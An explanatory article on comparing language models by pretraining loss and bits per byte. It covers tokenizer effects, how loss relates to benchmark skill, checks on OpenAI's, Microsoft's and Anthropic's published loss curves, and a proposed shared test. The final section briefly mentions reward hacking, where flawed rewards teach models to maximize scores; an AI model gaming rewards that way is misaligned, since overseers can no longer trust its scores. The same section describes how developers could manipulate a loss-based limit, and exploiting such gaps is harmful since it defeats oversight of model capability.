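Models with nearly equal overall rates can also differ by domain. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have overall rates of 6.79% and 6.80%, but Llama's rate is 7% lower on news and 1% lower on biology, while Qwen's is 3% lower on mathematics and 8% lower on C++.

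Tan and colleagues also looked at which kinds of text each model compresses better than expected from its overall score. Models that did better than expected on code also tended to do so on scientific papers, with a correlation of 0.838. The corresponding correlation between code and news was −0.015, so among models with similar overall scores, a ranking on news is a poor guide to their ranking on code.

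Changing the date had a smaller effect in the comparison of LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, where both gaps were under 2%. Contamination doesn't necessarily change a ranking either, since it may help all the models by similar amounts. *Uncheatable Eval* cites a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng, who found that contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders leaderboards. Evaluators should still check whether one model has had far more exposure to the test text than the others.

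A documented reversal caused only by removing boilerplate is harder to find. The closest evidence comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who warn that two collections of similar papers can differ because of differences in text processing rather than in the writing itself. Their C4 model had extreme perplexity on one set of academic papers but not on another, which suggests that processing can have an enormous effect on one model's score, but not that it reversed the ranking of two models.

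### A sensitivity check from start to finish

A sensitivity check repeats a comparison with different measurement choices to see whether the same model stays ahead. In this invented example, a company compares models G and H on 6 megabytes of biology papers, 1 megabyte of mathematics papers and 3 megabytes of code. G's tokenizer averages 4.0, 3.2 and 3.0 bytes per token on the three fields, and H's averages 4.6, 3.6 and 3.6. Each cell gives G's score, then H's, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

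| Change | Biology | Mathematics | Code | Overall | Overall leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: loss per token, pooled | 1.70 / 1.94 | 1.24 / 1.43 | 0.94 / 1.07 | 1.38 / 1.58 | G |
| Unit: bits per byte | 0.613 / 0.608 | 0.559 / 0.573 | 0.452 / 0.429 | 0.559 / 0.551 | H (changed) |
| Window: equal context in bytes | 0.598 / 0.600 | 0.541 / 0.561 | 0.446 / 0.427 | 0.547 / 0.544 | H |
| Average: equal weight for each field | 0.598 / 0.600 | 0.541 / 0.561 | 0.446 / 0.427 | 0.528 / 0.529 | G (changed) |
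| Text: boilerplate removed | 0.622 / 0.615 | 0.545 / 0.564 | 0.470 / 0.455 | 0.546 / 0.545 | H (changed) |

G has a lower loss per token than H in every field, partly because its tokens are shorter. After conversion to bits per byte, H leads on biology, on code and overall, while G still leads on mathematics.

Those scores come from separate windows of 2,048 tokens, which cover about 8,200 bytes of a biology paper for G but 9,400 for H. The evaluator therefore runs both models again with overlapping windows that give them the same text as context. Both improve, but G improves more because its original windows covered less text. G moves ahead on biology by 0.3%, although H still leads overall.

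So far the overall score has been a pooled average that weights biology at 60%, code at 30% and mathematics at 10%. With equal weights, mathematics counts for a third, and G's advantage there puts it ahead by 0.2%.

Finally, the evaluator removes publishers' notices from the papers and licence headers from the code, and scores the remaining text. Both models' bits per byte rise because the boilerplate was easy to predict. G's rise more on biology because G had learned the publishers' notices especially well. H again has the lower bits per byte on biology and, by 0.2%, overall.

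The overall leader has changed three times. The leader on biology has also changed three times, but it did so when the unit, the window and the text changed. H has led on code since the conversion to bits per byte, and G has led on mathematics throughout.

### When to report a ranking

An evaluator should report a ranking only if it holds under every defensible measurement choice, and otherwise call the models tied. A choice is defensible if the evaluator could justify it from the purpose of the comparison before seeing any scores. Loss per token isn't defensible when the tokenizers differ, so G's initial lead on code doesn't count against H.

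Models G and H tie on biology and overall. G provisionally wins on mathematics, and H on code. If scoring the cleaned text with separate windows is also defensible, the evaluator still has to do it, because changing both the text and the windows can have a different effect from changing each alone. A further test could overturn a provisional win, but it couldn't turn a tie back into a ranking.

Knowing how the model will be used can resolve some ties by ruling out measurement choices. If the company expects 60% of its text to be biology, 10% mathematics and 30% code, equal weights are no longer defensible. With the expected weights, H leads 0.551 to 0.559 with separate windows, 0.544 to 0.547 with equal context, and 0.562 to 0.569 on the cleaned text. The company could then rank H first overall if H also leads on the remaining test and the confidence interval for each difference excludes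 zero.

This rule will produce many ties, especially if the evaluator keeps adding alternatives. Listing the defensible choices in advance and reporting each field separately both limit the problem. Counting how many versions each model wins is not a good substitute. Winning six of eight versions doesn't mean a model has a 75% chance of being better, because the versions mostly reuse the same text and someone could add similar ones to raise the count. A tie means that the measurements don't settle the order, and one model may still be better than the other.

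Among the real models, Falcon3-7B and Llama-2-7B tie overall, because the leader depends on whether non-English text is included. Falcon3 leads by 13% on mathematics papers, which a different window is unlikely to reverse, but by only 2.5% on Markdown. The Markdown lead and Llama-3.1-8B's 1% lead over Qwen3-8B on biology both need checking with another window and a cleaned version of the text.

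## What a lower score says about skill in the domain

A ranking that holds under every defensible measurement choice shows which model predicts a field's text better, but someone choosing a model usually wants to know which will answer medical questions or write working code more reliably. Across models of very different sizes, lower loss on a field's text goes with higher test scores in that field. The link is much weaker among models that differ only in their tokenizers, and later training can greatly improve a model's skill without changing its pretraining loss.

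### Compression and benchmark scores across models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence for the link between lower scores and skill in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They compared 31 open base models (19 general-purpose, 9 for code and 3 for mathematics) on 12 benchmarks. For each of three skills, they scored the models on the newest matching text they could collect in 2023.

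| Skill | Text | Characters (millions) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages from Common Crawl | 131 | 5 |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly Python | 98 | 3 |
| Mathematics | arXiv mathematics papers | 101 | 4 |

The researchers gave every model a context window of 1,900 tokens and divided its total loss by the number of characters. The correlation between a model's average bits per character and its average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. The scores differed from the fitted line by about 3.1 percentage points. For each skill separately, the correlation was around −0.95.

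Loss correlated more strongly with test scores when the text matched the subject of the test. Scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, had a correlation of −0.930 with loss on textbooks and −0.890 with loss on web pages. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of Python and mathematics papers tracked their scores better than loss on either alone. Evaluators of a task that draws on two fields should therefore measure loss on text from both.

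The amount of text mattered less. On web pages, the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters, or roughly 3 megabytes of English.

Some models scored much better than their loss predicted. The DeepSeek-Coder models did so consistently on two coding benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues suspected, but could not check, that the developer had trained them on similar tasks. The three Qwen models did unusually well in mathematics. They also gave suspiciously high probabilities to the least predictable tokens in two of the benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions in training. Huang and colleagues reasonably left Qwen out of the mathematics correlation, so the −0.95 applies only to models that showed no obvious sign of having trained on the test questions.

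The 19 general-purpose models range from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, so much of the link between lower scores and skill may come from model size, as with the correlation between compression and MMLU scores in *Uncheatable Eval*.

Later studies support the link under narrower conditions. Du and colleagues (2024), cited in Schaeffer and Koyejo's survey of this work, found that models with the same training recipe, tokenizer and pretraining loss reach the same task scores. Gadre and colleagues found that average error over many tasks falls predictably as loss falls. But when Lourie and colleagues reanalysed such results in 2025, they found predictable scaling for fewer than half of the tasks. Average error can therefore follow loss closely even when error on many of the individual tasks doesn't.

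Even with a single tokenizer, loss isn't always the best predictor of skill. Developers often forecast a large model's accuracy in two stages, by predicting its loss from the amount of training computation and then its accuracy from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted a direct formula:

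−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ compute^α

They fitted A and α to smaller models, separately for each benchmark, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing scored zero. If α were 0.15, ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 50% to 61%. They then used the formula to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks. The error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The direct method extrapolated better than the two-stage method, which compounds the errors of both stages.

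The formula is more useful to a developer planning a series of similar models than to an outsider comparing finished ones, because it assumes the same training data and a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. Models from different developers differ in both, and loss on the field's text can at least reflect those differences.

### One network trained with 85 tokenizers

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed models that Meister had released. All have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use 85 different tokenizers. The different tokenizers also cause the models to vary in size, from 0.98 billion to 1.60 billion parameters, and in the number of training tokens, from 9.0 billion to 10.5 billion.

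Schaeffer and Koyejo measured bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks. For three of them, the text was each problem followed by its reference answer. The fourth, BLiMP, has no problems, so they used the grammatical sentence in each pair. They then compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. A negative correlation means models with fewer bits per byte tend to score higher.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Spread of scores ÷ run-to-run noise | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
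|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | +0.02 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions so that they pass tests | −0.28 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | −0.30 | 1.4 | 0.66 |

Even the strongest correlation, on GSM8K, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. For BLiMP and MBPP, the 95% confidence intervals include zero.

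The benchmark scores are noisy. Meister trained 17 of the configurations twice, which shows how much scores vary by chance. On MBPP, scores vary only 1.2 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. With that much noise, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with the scores at only about 0.51.

Dividing each correlation by this limit gives a rough estimate of the correlation without noise: −0.43 for MBPP, −0.36 for HumanEval and −0.45 for GSM8K, but still only +0.02 for BLiMP. Noise therefore weakens the measured correlations in mathematics and code, but it doesn't explain why the correlation is weakest on BLiMP, which has the least noisy scores.

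Other experiments with tokenizers had similar results. Liu and colleagues report in *SuperBPE* that bits per byte and task performance rank their models differently. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's survey, Land (2026) trained models with 20 random seeds and found that one family of tokenizers consistently gave lower bits per byte, but the task scores were too noisy to separate most of the methods.

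Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenization researcher, replied that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text from the pretraining mixture instead of on the benchmark. This works better on GSM8K. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a rank correlation of −0.65 between GSM8K scores and bits per byte on Meister's held-out mixture of web text, mathematics and code, compared with −0.22 for bits per byte on GSM8K's own text.

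The improvement doesn't extend to the other tests. On the same mixture, the rank correlation was −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP. Bits per byte on multilingual text correlated at +0.36 with MBPP scores, so models that predicted that text worse tended to write better Python. Bits per byte on held-out text can be a useful early signal, but an evaluator would need to check it against the skill of interest.

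### The three costs of an answer

One reason for the weak correlations is that loss counts every bit of a correct answer, whereas a test score depends on only some of them. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the total loss on the correct answer into three costs:

total bits = bits for giving one of the listed options + bits for choosing the right option + bits for spelling it out

Each term is minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability. The first is the probability that the response is one of the options, the second is the probability that it is the right option given that it is one of them, and the third is the probability of the exact wording given that the model has chosen the right option.

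One question in ARC, a science test, asks which safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. Evaluators often give the model only the question, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answers as continuations. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "safety goggles" | 1/64 | 1/8 |
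| Probability of "breathing mask" (correct) | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| Probability of "rubber gloves" | 1/128 | 1/32 |
| Probability of "lead apron" | 1/128 | 1/32 |
| Total for the four options | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Bits for giving a listed option | 4 | 2 |
| Bits for choosing the right one | 1 | 2 |
| Bits for spelling it out | 0 | 0 |
| Total bits for the correct answer | 5 | 4 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

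Model K needs 20% fewer bits for the correct answer but gets the question wrong, because it assigns a higher probability to the goggles than to the mask. It needs fewer bits because it gives more probability to answers in the style of the listed options. This doesn't affect accuracy, since multiplying all four probabilities by the same number wouldn't change which is highest. Spelling out the answer adds no bits because the program accepts only one wording for each option.

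The bits that come from the exact wording matter when a test accepts many wordings. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 12. One solution might use 3 × 4 and another 4 + 4 + 4, but the grader checks only the final number. If two models each have a 50% chance of reaching 12, that adds 1 bit to each total. If one model then gives the reference solution 1/64 of that probability and the other gives it 1/1,024, their totals are 7 and 11 bits, although they are equally accurate.

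No formula can remove this conflict. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a measure that depends only on the final answers can't reserve its best expected score for the true distribution of exact texts. Such a measure gives the same score to models that word the same answers differently, even if only one of them matches that distribution.

Untrained models show how large the irrelevant part can be. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, such a model's loss on the correct answers in MMLU averages about 135 bits, of which 95.5 are for giving a listed option and 40.0 for choosing the right one. The second figure is far above the 2 bits for a uniform guess among four options because an untrained model assigns much higher probability to whichever option has the fewest tokens. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them for giving a listed option, while accuracy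 stays at chance.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also measured the split on 49 trained models from Meister and from Altıntaş and colleagues, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. When the program compared the answers' full text, choosing the right option accounted for 3% to 46% of the difference in bits per byte across tokenizers, and giving a listed option at all accounted for the rest. Changing the tokenizer therefore mostly affected the part of the loss that accuracy doesn't measure.

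### Large and small differences in loss

These results are compatible with the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found. Their models differ greatly in size and training data, both of which can improve prediction and test scores together. The models in the 85-tokenizer experiment, by contrast, have the same training documents and number of layers, so their differences in skill are small and the tokenizer's effect on wording and format is relatively large.

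Small differences in loss are weak evidence of a difference in skill because models' scores spread around Huang and colleagues' line. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an error of 3.1 points for each model becomes about 4.4 points for the difference between two models. The chance that the model with the lower loss also has the higher average score then depends on how large a difference the line predicts.

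| Predicted difference in average score | Chance that the lower-loss model scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% |
| 5 points | 87% |
| 10 points | 99% |

The first row is close to what Schaeffer and Koyejo observed in pairs of models with nearly equal GSM8K scores. The model with lower bits per byte on the held-out mixture had the higher score in 61% of those pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table's percentages are only a rough guide for other models because they come from an average over 12 benchmarks, and a single medical or legal test would be noisier.

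The amount of training may also explain part of the contrast. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models and warn that their finding may not hold for models that have not yet developed the tested abilities. The models in the 85-tokenizer experiment were each trained on only about 10 billion tokens, too few to do mathematics or programming reliably. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that compression tracks intelligence only when a model is close to the true distribution of text. Repeating the 85-tokenizer experiment with larger, fully trained models would show whether the correlation strengthens.

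For now, a large gap between models' scores on a field's text is reasonable evidence of a difference in skill, provided that contamination, boilerplate and formatting don't explain it. Gao and colleagues trained models on the Pile and on filtered web pages, and the 46% gap between them on court opinions is large enough to investigate, though part of it reflects familiarity with the format. Llama-3.1-8B's 1% lead over Qwen3-8B on biology preprints is almost no reason to expect it to answer biology questions better.

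### Later training changes skill at the same loss

Pretraining loss describes the base model, so it can't reflect what the model learns afterwards. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

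The index is Anthropic's version of one created by Epoch AI, a research group, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single number. The Chinese technology site IT Home gives these figures from the comparison in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

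GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.2% in loss but by 22 points on the index. On Epoch AI's version of the index, o1 and o3 score 142.7 and 147.1, close to Anthropic's scores for them. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points per year on Epoch AI's version since September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress.

The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

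GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1 and o3, which both use long reasoning. GPT-4o lacks long reasoning, as GPT-4.5 does, and scores 10 points lower than GPT-4.5. Two models can't establish a trend, but the comparison fits the idea that loss is more informative among models with similar later training.

The index is general, so these figures don't show how much reinforcement learning improves skill in any particular field. The improvement probably varies by field, because developers can automatically reward a model for a program that passes a test or a correct mathematical answer, but legal arguments are harder to grade. Anyone choosing between finished models should test them directly on the intended tasks. Domain loss is more useful for choosing a base model to train further.

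### Domain loss before fine-tuning and skill after it

Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune for a field needs to know whether a lower loss on that field predicts greater skill after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested base models without further training, so their benchmark results don't settle this. The model that starts with a lower loss might keep its advantage, or fine-tuning might teach the other model most of what it lacked.

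Huang and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2023) as initial evidence that better compression by a base model is associated with better mathematical reasoning after fine-tuning. That study covers only LLaMA models, which share a tokenizer, so it doesn't test whether the relationship holds across tokenizers. The finding may also not carry over from mathematics, where answers are easy to check, to medicine or law.

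Lotz and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with different tokenizers in their translation tests, but they did not relate translation quality to the base models' loss on text from a particular field. So neither study shows that bits per byte on medical text, measured before fine-tuning, predicts medical skill afterwards when models use different tokenizers.

An experiment could test this with base models of similar size but different tokenizers:

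1. Measure each model's bits per byte on unseen text from the field.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same examples, choosing the learning rate separately for each so that one setting doesn't favour a particular model.
3. Repeat each fine-tuning run with another random seed to measure the noise.
4. Test the fine-tuned models on new tasks from the field.
5. Calculate the correlation between the original bits per byte and the final scores, and compare it with the strongest correlation the noise allows.

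The experiment would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 at the 5% significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of −0.3, like the one on GSM8K.

An organisation can choose between a few base models without establishing the general relationship between domain loss and skill. It can use domain loss to eliminate models that are far behind, fine-tune the rest on a small set of its own examples, and compare them on the work it wants done. If the remaining models differ by only 1% or 2% in bits per byte, it should choose between them based on the results after fine-tuning.

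## Checking a loss figure that a developer publishes

Outsiders usually can't score the strongest models, because the developers release neither the weights nor the full probabilities. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the loss figures developers choose to publish. Three developers published such figures in late 2026. OpenAI released a curve for its models on November 22, Microsoft had scored one of its models on the same text by the end of that month, and Anthropic released a curve for its models on December 4.

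### The checklist

A reader needs eight pieces of information to compare a published figure with another. The last column suggests how to treat the figure if a piece is missing.

| Item | What the developer should state | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Nats or bits, and whether per token, word or byte | Don't compare the figure with anyone else's |
| Tokenizer | Each model's tokenizer, and the text's size in tokens and bytes | Ignore differences that a change in token count could produce |
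| Text | Source, field, size and cleaning | Don't draw conclusions about a particular field |
| Date | The age of the text and each model's training cutoff | Allow for newer models knowing more recent material |
| Exposure | How the developer kept the text and near copies out of training | Assume that the models have seen any public text |
| Window | Context length, overlap and treatment of document boundaries | Ignore differences of 2% or 3% between developers |
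| Average | The weight of each document and field | Ask for separate scores by field |
| Uncertainty | The number of documents and an interval for each difference | Trust only large differences |

A developer's curve for its own models is easier to interpret than a comparison between developers. If the window and the averaging rule are the same for every model, they have little effect on the trend, even if outsiders don't know what they are.

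### What OpenAI measured

On its own codebase, OpenAI reported a log-perplexity, or loss per token, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI held out of training.

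Converting 0.76 to bits per byte requires the number of bytes per token in that snapshot. The tokenizers in *Uncheatable Eval* average between 2.96 and 4.04 bytes per token on Python. Using those values would give a range from 0.37 to 0.27 bits per byte, which is wider than the improvement since GPT-3.5 and so would be useless for comparing OpenAI's model with an open one.

A private codebase helps avoid contamination because other websites are unlikely to have copied it. But code in one company's repositories shares names, libraries and coding conventions. If OpenAI trained its newer models on other parts of the codebase, that alone would make those models better at predicting the held-out part. The newer models' training data may also cover programming libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

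A loss figure on code also covers only one domain. OpenAI says that code is a poor proxy for the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and suggests comparing them with modern models on general text. The same caution applies to later models if the share of code in their training data changed. Doubling that share, for example, could lower a model's loss on code much more than its loss on medical or legal text.

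The lowest possible loss on this text is also unknown. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of the measure and expects smaller gains to mean larger improvements in intelligence as models approach that floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is a 16% reduction in total loss. If the floor were 0.50, it would be a 37% reduction in the loss above the floor.

### The change of tokenizer

OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cl100k, has about 100,000 entries. GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about 200,000. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this change.

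The reported losses are 0.913 for GPT-4 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, a difference of 1.0%. If each is an average over the model's own tokens, GPT-4o's figure needs converting before the two are comparable:

GPT-4o's loss per cl100k token = 0.904 × (o200k tokens ÷ cl100k tokens)

The result depends on how many tokens each tokenizer needs for OpenAI's code. The following counts are hypothetical.

| o200k tokens, relative to cl100k | GPT-4o's converted loss | Improvement on GPT-4 |
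|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.913 | None |
| The same | 0.904 | 1.0% |
| 1% fewer | 0.895 | 2.0% |
| 3% fewer | 0.877 | 4.0% |

A 1% change in tokens per byte could therefore cancel or double the reported improvement. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected curve more likely understates GPT-4o's improvement than exaggerates it. Publishing both token counts would show which it does.

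The tokenizer matters far less for the 16% fall from 0.904 to 0.76. If OpenAI kept o200k for its later models, the change of tokenizer does not affect that part of the curve.

### How to read the steep fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted 13 base models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss falls by about 0.022 per year on the first line and 0.156 on the second, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

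Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. With a small sample, small differences such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 are unreliable, but sample size is a less convincing explanation for a fall of 0.15 when every model scores the same text.

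The change of tokenizer is not a convincing explanation either. If the loss had fallen by 0.156 per year over the roughly three years from GPT-4's release to February 2026, it would have dropped by about 0.45, to roughly half of GPT-4's figure. The new tokenizer could offset such a drop only if each o200k token covered nearly twice as much code as a cl100k token.

Changes in the training data are harder to rule out. More code in the training mixture, or more exposure to OpenAI's own repositories, could lower the loss on this snapshot without a similar improvement on other text. The best test would be to score the same 13 models on unseen text from several other fields. If the loss on court opinions and medical papers also fell much faster from early 2026, the acceleration would not be specific to code.

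A real acceleration could still have an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On this account, the steep section shows delayed progress arriving at once, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

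Epoch AI's capability index and a similar one from METR show no break matching the one in the loss curve. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering, and getting better at this can raise test scores while loss barely changes. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indexes could rise steadily through both periods. Under this explanation, the break in the loss curve can't be read as a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

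### Microsoft's score on the same text

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft scored its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gives a log-perplexity of 0.819 and describes it as in the same ballpark as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so tokenization does not bias the comparison.

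This is the only comparison between developers in the three disclosures that passes the first three checklist items. It supports the claim that MAI-2 Base predicts this code about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A claim that one of them is 1% better would also require matching windows and document boundaries, and an interval for the difference. OpenAI's models might also have an advantage on this code if they trained on related code from the same company, in which case MAI-2 Base could do relatively better on code from elsewhere.

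Microsoft's score is also relevant to Ord's concern. MAI-2 Base scored 9% below GPT-4o, presumably without training on OpenAI's private code, so a model doesn't seem to need that training to reach a loss near 0.82 on this text. This doesn't show how OpenAI's own models reached their scores.

Suleyman called access to OpenAI's evaluation set a special case. He said that comparing more developers would require other evaluation sets and might require measuring loss in bits per byte, because their tokenizers differ.

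### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's. The two companies used different data, so a lower number on one chart doesn't mean that company's model is better. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

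The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is safer to compare than the slopes themselves. Converting nats to bits multiplies both slopes by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The same is true of converting loss per token to loss per byte, provided that the tokenizer stays the same along the curve. OpenAI's fall of 0.156 per year depends on the unit, so comparing it with Anthropic's annual fall would be meaningless. Even the ratios are only roughly comparable, because loss improves at different rates on different kinds of text.

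A lower loss can also come from more training compute alone. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If developers gave a figure like this for every point on a curve, readers could separate gains in efficiency from increases in compute.

### What a shared test would need

A shared test would need common text that no developer had trained on, results in bits per byte, a neutral party to run the scoring, and a way to keep the text secret until every model had finished. The last two requirements conflict with how developers work. They won't hand over their weights, and if the tester sends them the text, they can train on it. One possible procedure avoids both problems:

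1. Each developer gives the tester a checksum of its model's weights, so that it can't change the model later.
2. The tester then collects text from several fields, using only documents that appeared after that date or private documents that their owners agree to lend.
3. The tester brings the text to an isolated machine in each developer's data centre and runs the same scoring program on every model.
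4. The machine reports only the total bits for each document, and the tester deletes the text from it.
5. The tester publishes bits per byte for each field, with confidence intervals, and releases whatever text it is allowed to after retiring it.

The program should give every model the same pieces of text, with windows defined in bytes. It should also check that the probabilities add up to 1 at each position. Otherwise, a faulty or dishonest program could report a probability close to 1 for every correct token and get a nearly perfect score.

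Choosing the text after developers fix their models removes most of the need to keep it secret, but the text's difficulty then varies between rounds. Scoring the same anchor models in every round could make the results comparable. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a few megabytes of text per field might be enough.

According to IT之家, Kaplan proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies. The tester would need some of the access those auditors would have to confirm that the model on the isolated machine is the one the developer actually uses.

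### Arguments for and against a shared test

The main argument for a shared test is that loss can be measured across a very wide range of ability. OpenAI points out that GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time, while most modern benchmarks would be meaningless for GPT-2. Loss on a fixed text can measure both models. It may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for, though not which ones. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its own text, but doesn't know what they will be.

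OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, considers such limits better than limits on computation. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, so models could keep improving even if computation were limited.

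Some researchers reject loss on a fixed text for comparing models with different training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten benchmarks instead, although this made the results noisier. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters that much, a developer could gain a large advantage from a test text that resembles its training data. Using text from many fields would reduce the problem. The objection is also weaker for someone who only wants to know which finished model predicts medical text better, whatever the reason.

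According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy. Loss also does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that flawed reward systems can teach models to maximize scores.

Developers also have commercial reasons to refuse. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Mowshowitz thought securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing its loss before December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends, but Anthropic published it on December 4. He also argues that comparisons across companies can wait, because each company's progress relative to its own earlier models matters most at first.

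The most serious objection is that developers could manipulate the loss. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. Developers want a low loss in an ordinary comparison, and secret test text makes it hard to get one dishonestly, but under a limit they would want a high loss. Suppose a model's loss on code were not allowed to fall below 0.70, and a planned model would reach 0.69. Its developer could leave some code out of pretraining, pass the test at 0.75, and then train the model on the missing code. The developer could also train the model on code with unusual formatting, so that ordinary code looked less familiar during the test.

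Keeping the text secret or using a neutral tester would not reveal this, because the scores would be correct. To detect it, the tester would have to inspect the training data and repeat the test after any further training on text. A shared test would therefore be easier to trust for comparing base models than for enforcing a limit. Enforcing a limit would also require tests of what the finished models can do.
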